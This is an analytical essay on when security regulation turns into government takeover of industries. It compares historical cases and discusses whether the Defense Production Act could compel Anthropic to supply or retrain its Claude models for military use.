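Cheng and Katzke describe a case where they think the government would take over a company completely. In 2035, a startup has built an AI model to help design vaccines. The model also makes it easy to design viruses that would kill members of a particular ethnic group, or even one particular person. More than a hundred laboratories around the world could build such a virus if they had the design. The government buys all the startup's shares at their current value, makes its staff government employees and moves them into a national AI agency. It also claims the intellectual property and bans private research on the technique.

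| Measure in the scenario | Nearest precedent | What the precedent lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting the staff | FBI checks for select agents | Little |
| Licensing related research | Select Agent registration and approval of certain experiments | It covers organisms and toxins, not software |
| Access for the government only | Smallpox stocks | Smallpox had no commercial users |
| A ban on the technique | The 2026 funding ban | It doesn't bind private money |
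| Ownership of the intellectual property | The atomic patents revoked in 1946 | They covered military uses, not medicine |
| Purchase of the whole company | None in American biological research | |
| Compulsory government employment | None outside the military draft | |

The ban on the technique would be a large extension of existing policy, though it looks like a small one. The U.S. Government policy does not apply to purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. It would apply if someone made the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government plans a group to monitor developments in computational work. A law against running a certain kind of model on a private computer would resemble the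 secrecy rules for nuclear weapon designs more than any rule in biology, and a court might well ask whether it violates free speech.

Compulsory employment is the least plausible part. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, so scientists could quit their new employer unless Congress drafted them. Cheng and Katzke themselves call conscription of this kind unprecedented.

A smaller version of the scenario has already happened with chemical weapons. In 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, reported that they had changed a drug-design model to favor toxic molecules. In under six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers published a warning without the molecules' structures, and the company stayed in private hands. This case is weak evidence about what would happen in 2035, because making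 a nerve agent takes skill and controlled ingredients, while the virus in the scenario is easy to build and could spread by itself.

Buying the startup would give the government the model and a team that could work on defenses, and paying the shareholders might persuade the company to report its discovery instead of hiding it. But the purchase wouldn't stop a hundred other laboratories from building the virus if the design leaked. DNA screening would help stop them, at least where suppliers take part.

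Congress could also treat the model itself somewhat like a select agent. The startup would have to register it, submit its staff to FBI checks, allow unannounced inspections and get approval before sending a copy to anyone. Its shareholders would still own the company, but these rules might leave it with very little to sell.

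## When has security regulation turned into a government takeover?

After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress let private laboratories keep dangerous germs under tighter rules. That same autumn, it voted to replace airport screeners, who worked for private companies under federal rules, with federal employees. Several other industries were already regulated when a security scare occurred. Governments took over some of them, and comparing those with the rest gives some idea of why.

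### Railroads in the First World War

Railroads were among the most heavily regulated American industries in 1917. The Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal agency founded in 1887, could cap their rates and block increases, and other laws barred competing lines from pooling their traffic. Taxes and operating costs rose while the law held rates down. By late 1915 many lines were in receivership, a form of court-supervised insolvency, according to History.com's *U.S. government takes over control of nation's railroads*.

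When the United States entered World War I in April 1917, the railroad companies formed a Railroads' War Board to coordinate traffic themselves. EBSCO's *The Use of US Railroads During Wartime* attributes the board's failure to the difficulty of making quick decisions and putting military freight first across many competing companies. Existing rules also forbade some of the cooperation that the war required. Loaded cars piled up near the Eastern ports with nowhere to unload.

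On December 26 President Woodrow Wilson announced that the government would take possession of the railroads two days later. He relied on a clause in the Army's 1916 spending law and put William McAdoo, his Treasury secretary and son-in-law, in charge. The government never took title. It rented the railroads, as Burns explains in *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)*. In the Federal Control Act of March 21, 1918, the U.S. Congress (1918) set the terms:

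- The government could guarantee each company a yearly payment of up to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917.
- The government kept any income above that sum. If revenue fell short, a federal fund of $500 million covered the gap.
- Companies needed the president's approval to issue securities or to pay more than their usual dividend.
- The president could set rates, and the Interstate Commerce Commission could review them only after they took effect.
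- Control had to end within 21 months of the ratification of peace.

McAdoo now made the decisions that no rule covered, so the government controlled the railroads without owning them. The congestion eased during 1918. The Railroad Administration merged services and ordered standard equipment, including more than 100,000 cars, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*. Some of the improvement probably came from suspending the antitrust and pooling laws, which Congress could have done without a takeover. Wages and other costs rose faster than rates, and taxpayers covered a loss of roughly a billion dollars.

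Shortly after the war, McAdoo asked Congress for five more years of federal control of the railroads. Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways* recounts his argument that the railroads needed huge investments that private owners were unlikely to make. The railroad unions wanted permanent public ownership. Congress refused both and returned the lines to their owners on March 1, 1920, with a guaranteed profit for the first six months.

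### The telephones that nobody needed to seize

The government had much weaker reasons to take over the telephones. AT&T, the dominant company, had settled an antitrust dispute in 1913 with the Kingsbury Commitment, agreeing to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competitors without approval, and connect independent companies to its long-distance lines. The network worked well enough, but Postmaster General Albert Burleson had for years wanted to take it over. In January 1914 he sent the Senate a report of nearly 150 pages in favor of public ownership, according to *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013). Four years later, a bill for permanent government operation died in committee.

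Burleson got the takeover he wanted by supporting a temporary wartime power. In June 1918 he warned Congress that spies might use the wires and that a large part of the system faced paralysis. The immediate worry was a telegraph strike. Western Union was resisting a union, and its president said publicly that he would rather have a government takeover than give in. Wilson gave assurances that he would use the power only if the telegraph workers struck. The House approved the resolution 222 to 4. Wilson signed it on July 16 and used the power six days later, although no emergency had arisen. The economist Douglas Galbi finds no specific wartime need that clearly justified taking every telephone system in the country (*Government takeover of all telephone systems*, Purple Motes, 2010).

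The Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone network, so Burleson told the companies' officers and employees to carry on as before. In October he signed a contract that preserved AT&T's dividend of $8 a share, paid its taxes and protected it against losses. In December he handed operations to a board made up entirely of industry executives. So AT&T's managers kept running much the same system, with less risk to their shareholders.

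Burleson still had real control. He wanted the Commercial Cable Company to combine its undersea cables with those of Western Union, its main rival. When Commercial Cable refused, he removed its officers, directors and owners from any supervisory role and put his own appointee in charge. His order taking control of the cables dates from November 18, a week after the fighting ended, which makes the military justification hard to believe.

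He also pressed competing telephone companies to merge and approved 34 consolidations. Customers disliked his rate increases, and his relations with the unions were bad. The government returned the wires at midnight on July 31, 1919, after exactly one year. Janson and Yoo conclude that governments struggle to oversee an industry that needs heavy investment while its technology is changing fast.

### Airport screeners after September 11

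From 1973, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required airlines to screen passengers, and the airlines hired contractors to do it. GAO reported in 2000 that screener turnover averaged 126% a year at 19 large airports, and that screeners often earned less than the airport's fast-food workers. That year Argenbright, one of the biggest contractors, pleaded guilty to charges over untrained screeners and falsified records in Philadelphia. The FAA had been working for years on a rule to certify screening companies but still hadn't issued it by September 11, 2001.

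The September 11 attacks destroyed public confidence in private airport screening, but they are weaker evidence against the screeners than they seem. Federal rules allowed passengers to carry knives with blades shorter than four inches, so the screeners may have been following the rules when they let the hijackers' knives through.

The Senate voted 100 to 0 to make airport screeners federal employees. The House rejected that approach by 218 to 214 and voted to keep the contractors but supervise them more closely. President George W. Bush signed a compromise on November 19 that mostly followed the Senate bill. It gave a new agency, the Transportation Security Administration, one year to replace the contractors. The agency hired more than 50,000 people and met the deadline.

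The government took over airport security screening without buying any of the companies that did it. One contractor, Huntleigh, sued for compensation under the takings clause. A federal appeals court rejected its claim in 2008, reasoning that the government hadn't acquired Huntleigh's contracts and had only left them without a purpose.

Screener turnover fell, but nobody has shown convincingly that federal screeners find more weapons than contractors did. Contractors missed about a fifth of the test objects in a 1987 trial. In 2015, according to leaked results, undercover inspectors got banned items past federal screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The tests were too different for a fair comparison. Airports can now apply to use contractors again under federal supervision, and about twenty airports, including San Francisco, use them. Federal employees screen passengers nearly everywhere else.

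### Encryption and the Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each bit added to a key doubles the number of possible keys an eavesdropper has to try. Intelligence agencies therefore wanted foreigners to use short keys. Until 1996, American export law classed strong encryption as a munition, alongside missiles and tanks, and software companies could easily export only products with keys of about 40 bits. Netscape therefore published one version of its web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else.

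The government also worried about criminals at home. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but left a way in for the police. It worked like this:

1. The manufacturer gave each chip its own secret key and split a record of the key into two halves.
2. Two government agencies each stored one half.
3. During a call, the chip also sent a data field that identified it and carried the key for that call in encrypted form.
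4. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could read the field, collect both halves from the agencies, and decrypt the call.

Companies didn't have to use the chip. The government hoped to make it the standard by buying thousands of Clipper telephones and making rival products hard to export. Few private customers wanted a telephone whose keys the government held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could forge the data field and keep the encryption while preventing the police from decrypting it. The chip had failed commercially within a couple of years.

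The export controls lasted longer but failed for similar reasons. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in eight days using spare time on about 120 computers. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The rules therefore limited American exports to encryption that amateurs could break, while foreign firms sold better products. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign encryption products in 35 countries.

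The courts added to the pressure in 1999, when a federal appeals panel ruled that the controls on publishing encryption source code violated the First Amendment, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The Clinton administration gave way, and from January 2000 companies could export most retail encryption products, with keys of any length, after a one-time technical review.

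A takeover never made sense, because even if the government had seized Netscape, PGP would still have been on computers all over the world. Encryption software is as easy to copy as model weights, but a single programmer could write it, while nobody can train a frontier model alone.

### Buying the pictures

Commercial satellite imaging looked like a better candidate for state control. For decades only governments had taken sharp pictures from space. A 1992 law and a 1994 presidential directive let private companies do it under licence. The Commerce Department limited how much detail they could sell. In a crisis, it could also order them to stop taking or selling pictures of an area, a power known as "shutter control".

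Ikonos, the first satellite whose one-meter-resolution images were sold commercially, was launched in September 1999. Two years later American forces attacked Afghanistan, and the Pentagon didn't want anyone else to see satellite pictures of the war. It bought exclusive rights to the images from the operator, Space Imaging, for about two months at roughly $1.9 million a month, rather than ordering the company to switch off the camera over the country. The purchase gave the Pentagon useful pictures as well as secrecy, and avoided the lawsuit that news organizations might have brought over an order.

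The government has since relaxed the limits, mainly because foreign companies could sell equally sharp images. Its own purchases kept the American operators in business, and when it cut its spending in 2012, GeoEye, one of the two main companies, had to merge with the other. Being the main customer gives the government influence over the companies, though private investors still own them. In March 2025, during a dispute with Kyiv, Washington cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images provided through a government program, then restored it within days.

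### British Steel: orders first, ownership later

The Chinese company Jingye bought British Steel in 2020 for £70 million and pledged to invest £1.2 billion over ten years. In March 2025 it began consulting on closing the plant at Scunthorpe, which it said was losing £700,000 a day. Scunthorpe has the last two blast furnaces in Britain, and restarting one that has gone cold is very expensive. Talks over public funding failed, and ministers accused Jingye of refusing to buy enough raw materials to keep the furnaces running.

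Parliament met on a Saturday in April and passed an emergency law that day. The law let ministers tell British Steel how to use its assets, and anyone who disobeyed risked prison. LBC's *British Steel taken into public ownership to 'protect the UK’s national interest'* notes that the government took no stake at the time. Jingye, the company's owner, kept its shares but lost most of its control over the plant.

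The government had put £484 million into this arrangement by May 2026, according to Outlook India's *Why Britain's Steel Nationalisation Is Triggering A Diplomatic Row With China*. Eastern Eye's *Why the UK has taken British Steel back into public ownership* reports that the National Audit Office estimated the cost at about £1.3 million a day, nearly twice the loss that Jingye had claimed. Ministers looked for a private buyer and tried to agree on a rescue plan with Jingye, but neither effort worked. Parliament then passed a second law, which received royal assent on July 15, 2026, and the state took ownership of the company the next day.

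After taking emergency control, the government was paying the losses of a company that Jingye still owned. Any public money it spent on new furnaces would have increased the value of Jingye's shares. That made it hard for the government to keep control without taking ownership, though the outcome might have been different for a profitable company with willing buyers.

The new law leaves compensation to an independent assessor, who may award nothing. Jingye says it will pursue full compensation "to the very end", according to Legit.ng's *British Steel Nationalisation Sparks Compensation Battle with Chinese Firm*. Ministers promised that draft rules on how to value the claim would come in the autumn of 2026.

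### Nexperia: a veto, then a court

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech since the late 2010s, makes simple, cheap chips that cars need in large numbers. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister issued an order under a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods because he feared that know-how and production would leave Europe. No minister had used the law in this way before. The order, which became public in October, let him block or reverse certain company decisions, such as moving equipment or technology abroad, but left everyday business to the managers.

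The Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that can intervene in badly run companies, went further after Nexperia's European managers complained to it. In October it suspended the chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, appointed a director, and put the votes attached to Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent administrator. IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026) mentions allegations that Zhang had placed large orders with another company he owned.

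China responded by blocking exports of chips from Nexperia's plant there, and Honda had to halt production of some cars. According to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*, Beijing lifted the ban after President Trump met President Xi Jinping, and in November the Dutch minister suspended his order as a "show of goodwill". The order had been in force for only seven weeks. The court's measures stayed in force, and in February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation.

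By then the company had split in practice, with its Chinese arm ignoring instructions from the Netherlands. The dispute has continued in both countries' courts. China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026) reported in September that a Chinese court had frozen $318 million in assets belonging to Nexperia and a related Dutch equipment maker. In November the Dutch court told Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

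Nexperia's court-appointed officials are now asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials deny planning to divide the company, while Wingtech says they proposed separating Nexperia's Chinese operations. Wingtech still owns the shares but can't vote them. The Dutch state owns none of the company and has suspended its veto, so Nexperia is under court control, which may end in a sale from one private owner to another.

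### Which conditions separate the takeovers?

Seven conditions might plausibly push a government from rules to a takeover:

- **Failure:** something visibly went wrong, or was about to, under the existing rules.
- **Refusal:** companies wouldn't do what officials wanted.
- **Emergency law:** a war or a crisis gave officials powers they normally lack.
- **Customer:** the state bought most of the output.
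- **Few firms:** officials had only a handful of companies to deal with.
- **Distress:** the companies were short of money.
- **Runnable assets:** the state could take hold of the business and keep it working.

The table applies them to the cases above, and to nuclear weapons and dangerous germs. Some of the scores are debatable.

| Case | What the state did | Failure | Refusal | Emergency law | Customer | Few firms | Distress | Runnable assets |
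|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1917 | Ran them for 26 months | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Telephones and telegraph, 1918 | Controlled them for a year | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Airport screening, 2001 | Took over the work | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| British Steel, 2025 | Directed it, then nationalized it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
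| Nexperia, 2025 | Held a veto; a court took control | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Nuclear weapons, 1946 | Owned them from the start | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dangerous germs, 2001 | Regulated | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Encryption, 1990s | Regulated, then retreated | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Satellite imaging, 2001 | Regulated and bought | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

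Nuclear weapons work began under government control, so it can't show what turns regulation into a takeover. In the other cases, the state took over where it had an emergency law, there were assets it could run, and either something had gone wrong or the companies had refused to cooperate. It had the law and the assets to take over satellite imaging but didn't, as the companies cooperated and nothing went wrong. Encryption companies resisted but had nothing useful to seize.

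The two American responses of 2001 make the best comparison, because the same Congress was reacting to attacks in the same few weeks. Screening is a fairly simple job that's much the same at every airport, and a new agency could train people to do it within a year. Research on dangerous germs consists of hundreds of different projects that depend on the scientists who designed them, so taking over the laboratories would have given the government little more than buildings and equipment.

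The telephone takeover fits the pattern least well. Nothing had failed, and the only company resisting was Western Union, in a dispute over a union. Burleson's long campaign for public ownership probably mattered more than any condition in the table.

Emergency law is also a weaker predictor of takeovers than it looks. Officials nearly always need special legal powers to take over a business, so finding such powers in every takeover shows little more than that the takeovers were legal. Knowing why legislatures grant these powers would be more useful.

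The number of companies, the state's role as main customer, and financial distress don't separate the takeovers from the other cases. Wilson took over the railroads even though there were hundreds of them. Where the state was the main customer, it could often get what it wanted by paying, as it did with satellite images and still does with most arms. Distress has more to do with how a takeover ends. AT&T's owners were glad to have their business back, but nobody offered to take on the losses at the Scunthorpe steelworks. After Penn Central went bankrupt, Congress set up a government-backed company, Conrail, to run failing lines in the Northeast from 1976. The government sold its shares in 1987, once the company was making money. Distress doesn't always lead to a takeover, since the uranium enricher USEC and the vaccine maker BioPort both got government money while they stayed private.

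An eighth condition may matter more than any of the seven: whether the government wanted an activity to continue or to stop. Officials took over railroads, telephones, checkpoints and blast furnaces because they wanted them to keep working. With encryption, germs and satellite pictures, they mostly wanted to keep something from spreading. A government can forbid an export without running the exporter's business, but ordering a furnace to stay hot does little if the owner has stopped buying coal. Roosevelt seized coal mines in 1943 to keep them producing, but when his officials wanted gold mining to stop, they closed the mines without seizing them. In the Nexperia case, the minister wanted both to keep chips flowing and to stop technology from leaving, and his response fell somewhere between a ban and a takeover.

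All this rests on very little evidence. Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them, so another rule would probably fit the table just as well. Seven of the nine cases are American, and the cases aren't independent, since the railroad takeover made the telephone takeover easier to propose.

The choice of cases also exaggerates the danger of a takeover, because historians write about seizures more than about uneventful regulation. After 2001, for example, officials worried that terrorists might attack chemical plants. In 2006 Congress authorized federal security rules for the riskiest plants, and in 2023 it let the program lapse. The plants stayed private throughout. A fair sample would include many such industries, and takeovers would look much rarer.

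### Do emergency powers outlast the emergency?

Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, argued in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan* that governments grow in crises and never fully shrink back, a process he compared to a ratchet. *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (Higgs, 2009) divides this process into five phases: normality, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and a new normality. Higgs defines a government's "true size" as an imaginary index that combines its size, scope and power. He claims that even after retrenchment, a government's true size is larger than it would have been if it had kept growing at its steady pre-crisis rate.

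He attributes the expansion partly to plans that officials already had but couldn't get approved in normal times. When frightened voters demand action, officials can put those plans into effect. Burleson's telephone scheme fits this pattern almost perfectly. Afterwards, the people who benefit from an emergency program fight to keep it. The War Finance Corporation, which steered capital to war industries, moved on to financing farm exports after 1918. The agency that built cargo ships for the war became a government shipping line.

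The railroads and telephones fit poorly with a strong version of this thesis, in which a government keeps what it takes, because officials asked to keep both systems but had to return them. The Railroad Administration formally existed until 1939, according to the National Archives' *Records of the United States Railroad Administration [USRA]*, but after 1920 it only settled accounts.

They fit Higgs's actual claim better, since he expects some retrenchment. The law that returned the railroads also let the Interstate Commerce Commission control their profits and rate of return, according to *USRA and Utah Railroads*. Burleson's mergers also outlasted his control and helped AT&T recover its monopoly, so the emergency left behind a more powerful company as well as a more closely regulated industry.

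It is hard to say whether the war caused these changes. Congress had been tightening railroad regulation since 1887 and might have limited profits anyway. Econlib (2014) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who makes the broader objection that most growth in government would probably have happened without war. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet it has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy.

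Statistical work gives Higgs some support. *Crises and government* (2018) finds that currency crises are followed by larger government over the next five years, and by a bigger increase over ten. But a larger budget isn't a takeover, and the countries that suffer currency crises may differ from others in ways that also make their governments grow.

Congress returned the railroads and telephones before it had to. It had tied both takeovers to the ratification of peace, but the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, and the United States remained formally at war until 1921. Congress acted early because owners wanted their property back, customers resented higher rates, and state regulators wanted their authority back. The takeover of airport screening had no such opponents. The airlines had paid for screening and taken the blame when it failed, so they were happy to hand it over.

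## Can the US government force an AI company to supply what it wants?

In 1917 President Wilson took possession of the railroads to put military freight first. Since 1950 the Defense Production Act has let a president get a similar result by ordering a company to accept the government's business and serve it ahead of other customers, while the owners keep the company. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its Claude models for two purposes. He never issued the order, so no court has decided what the Act lets the government require of an AI company. It almost certainly lets the government go ahead of other customers for a model that is already on sale. It might let the government override the seller's conditions, but it probably doesn't let it make the company train a different model.

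### What the Defense Production Act contains

The original Defense Production Act gave the president seven sets of powers. When Congress renewed it in 1953, it kept three, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. It dropped the powers to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labor disputes, and control consumer and real estate loans. The government can therefore still use the Act to command what a company produces, but no longer to take the company or its equipment.

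Title I of the Defense Production Act contains the power that officials use most, which lets them put government orders first. An agency marks a contract as a "rated" order. The supplier must normally accept it, fill it before unrated work and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. If the order were for an AI model, the government would get the same product as everyone else but sooner, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) by Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota.

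Title I also lets the president require companies to accept contracts, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. During the Korean War, officials used the allocation power to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they used it to redirect vaccines and test kits. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, has found that apart from the pandemic, presidents barely used it after Korea. The power suits chips better than models, because a chip in use for one customer's training run is unavailable to anyone else, while any number of agencies can run copies of one model.

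Under Title III, the government offers companies money instead of giving them orders. It can lend to them, guarantee their loans, subsidize them or promise to buy what they make. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) counts at least $13.1 billion that Congress has appropriated for the Act since the 2020 budget year, and the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027. Companies can decline the money, as long as they can raise it elsewhere.

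Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to require reports on large training runs. Developers had to disclose their training plans and test results, who held the model weights, and how they protected those weights. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to collect this information every quarter, but it hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

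Critics of the 2023 order thought Congress meant the information power for surveying industrial capacity, not for supervising the safety of new products. Rozenshtein thinks Biden's precedent makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. But Biden used the Act only to require reports, so the precedent does little to settle whether officials may dictate what a company sells.

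Title VII also gives competitors some protection from antitrust law when they make voluntary agreements for national defense. In June 2026 Trump authorized the Pentagon to arrange such agreements among weapons makers, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. AI companies might be able to use the same provision to pool information about attacks on their systems.

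### A law that keeps expiring

Most of the Defense Production Act lapses unless Congress renews it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then extended it twice, the second time to September 30, 2026. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts, though they can arguably still place rated orders under some existing ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's note *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*.

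The latest extension is even shorter. On September 2, Trump signed a stopgap spending law that funds the government through December 11, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of the law's extension provisions, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moves the Act's expiry to that day and changes nothing else in the Act.

A bigger revision has made less progress. In April the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew the Act until 2031 and, according to the Congressional Research Service, allow priority orders only in response to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. As of mid-August, the bill had no counterpart in the Senate. The limit would be weaker than it sounds, because presidents declare national emergencies freely and dozens are in force at any time.

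### A contract with two exceptions

The Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy Anthropic had written for government customers. That September the department insisted on being able to use the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then gave up all but two restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which summarizes the company's court filing. It still would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" wording, which permitted neither restriction, into all its AI contracts within 180 days.

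On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if Amodei refused. He also described the company as a "supply chain risk", meaning that its products were unsafe for the military to buy. Rozenshtein points out that this description is hard to reconcile with an order under the Act, which would imply that the military couldn't do without those products.

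The Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out with a product it has bought. Voters can remove the officials who make the laws on war and surveillance, but not Anthropic's board. A commander also has to know before an operation whether the software will work. If every supplier kept its own list of acceptable missions, officers might have to negotiate with a company's lawyers during a crisis. The department said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement, and objected only to a vendor making the final decision.

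Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to control weapons on their own, and that a model could make surveillance far more intrusive than existing law was written to handle. For example, agencies can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers, and a model could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. The company had openly stated its limits on both uses, and the Pentagon had originally agreed to them. Sellers routinely attach conditions to software, and a buyer who dislikes them can buy from someone else.

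The Pentagon seems right that elected officials should decide what the armed forces do. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to force a company to supply it when that company would rather lose the contract, at least while competitors are willing to take the work. Anthropic's point about outdated surveillance law has a similar weakness, since it is mainly an argument for Congress to change the law. Rozenshtein thinks that Congress should write the rules for military AI, and that Anthropic would probably have been more comfortable selling to the Pentagon if Congress had done so.

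### Three things the Pentagon could have ordered

The legal strength of an order under the Act would depend on what it demanded. A demand for faster access to Claude on the existing terms would have been an ordinary priority order, and Anthropic wasn't refusing such access.

More likely, the Pentagon wanted the same model without the two contractual limits. The weights wouldn't change, so the government could argue that it was ordering an existing product on different terms. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms, but the department can direct otherwise. The allocation power may help the government more, because it lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without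 them.

Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government, though he quotes Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied the Act, as saying that neither side has "a slam dunk". Anthropic's earlier concessions might have hurt its case, because a company that drops most of its restrictions for one customer has a harder time persuading a judge that restrictions are part of the product. Anthropic could still point out that it refused to drop these two restrictions, even with a large contract at stake.

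The third possible demand was to retrain Claude. Deleting a restriction from the contract wouldn't stop Claude from refusing any requests that Anthropic had trained it to refuse. To remove a refusal, Anthropic's engineers would have to collect examples of the behavior the Pentagon wanted, train a new version on them and test whether the change had damaged anything else.

That looks much more like making a new product. The Commerce regulations normally let a company reject a rated order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, have claimed that they can make companies accept orders for things those companies don't ordinarily make. Baker replies that Congress would have to grant that power clearly, and that it hasn't. The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines "services" to include the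 development of a critical technology item.

The closest precedent is the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders to support their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused, because he thought the government wanted authority that Congress had chosen not to give it. The Defense Production Act would give the government a stronger legal basis, since it lets the government compel production. But a judge reluctant to make Apple undermine its own security might be just as reluctant to make Anthropic undo its safety training.

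An order to retrain would also be hard to enforce. Officials can count tanks but would struggle to tell a halfhearted attempt at retraining from an honest one that failed.

### Major questions and free speech

Anthropic could also have invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts look for clear authorization from Congress before letting officials claim a power of vast economic or political importance. Rozenshtein notes that the doctrine figured in the Supreme Court's recent decision against most of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government would reply that Congress passed the Defense Production Act so that presidents could direct private industry, and deliberately worded it broadly. That reply is strong for priority orders, fairly strong for changes to the terms of sale, and weak for retraining, where the text is vaguest.

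The free-speech objection also applies mainly to retraining. If a developer's choices about how a model behaves are editorial choices, then an order to remove Claude's refusals would make Anthropic express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some of social media companies' choices about arranging posts as protected expression, but several justices doubted how far the principle extends. The government could answer that it wanted a tool for its own staff, who wouldn't mistake the output for Anthropic's opinions. A missile maker has no recognized constitutional right to build its political views into a guidance system. But Claude, unlike a missile, produces language, so a court would have to choose between imperfect analogies to social media and to weapons.

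Willful refusal to obey an order under Title I is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison. Bullock therefore expected Anthropic to comply under protest if an order came, and to ask a court to suspend it within days. Rozenshtein suspected that Hegseth didn't need to win such a case, because the threat alone might change the company's behavior. But Anthropic let the deadline pass.

### Two designations and two courts

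On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do business with it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, an article for government contractors, notes that officials had historically used this label only for foreign adversaries.

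OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work the same night. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. Within days, after public criticism, it added a clause against intentional surveillance of Americans. By OpenAI's account, the Pentagon accepted limits on the same two subjects that concerned Anthropic. The main difference is that OpenAI's original limits relied largely on existing law and Pentagon policy, while Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed more.

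On March 4 Hegseth sent Anthropic two formal notices under two different statutes. Congress wrote both laws because it feared that a hostile supplier could hide spying or sabotage in equipment the government buys. They differ in ways that turned out to matter:

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defense secretary and the heads of the armed services | The head of any executive agency |
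| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that the agency buys |
| Whose interference counts | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Company's right to respond first | None in the statute | Notice and 30 days, except in urgent cases |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |

On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, which suspended the measures before her while the case continued. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to temporarily suspend the other designation.

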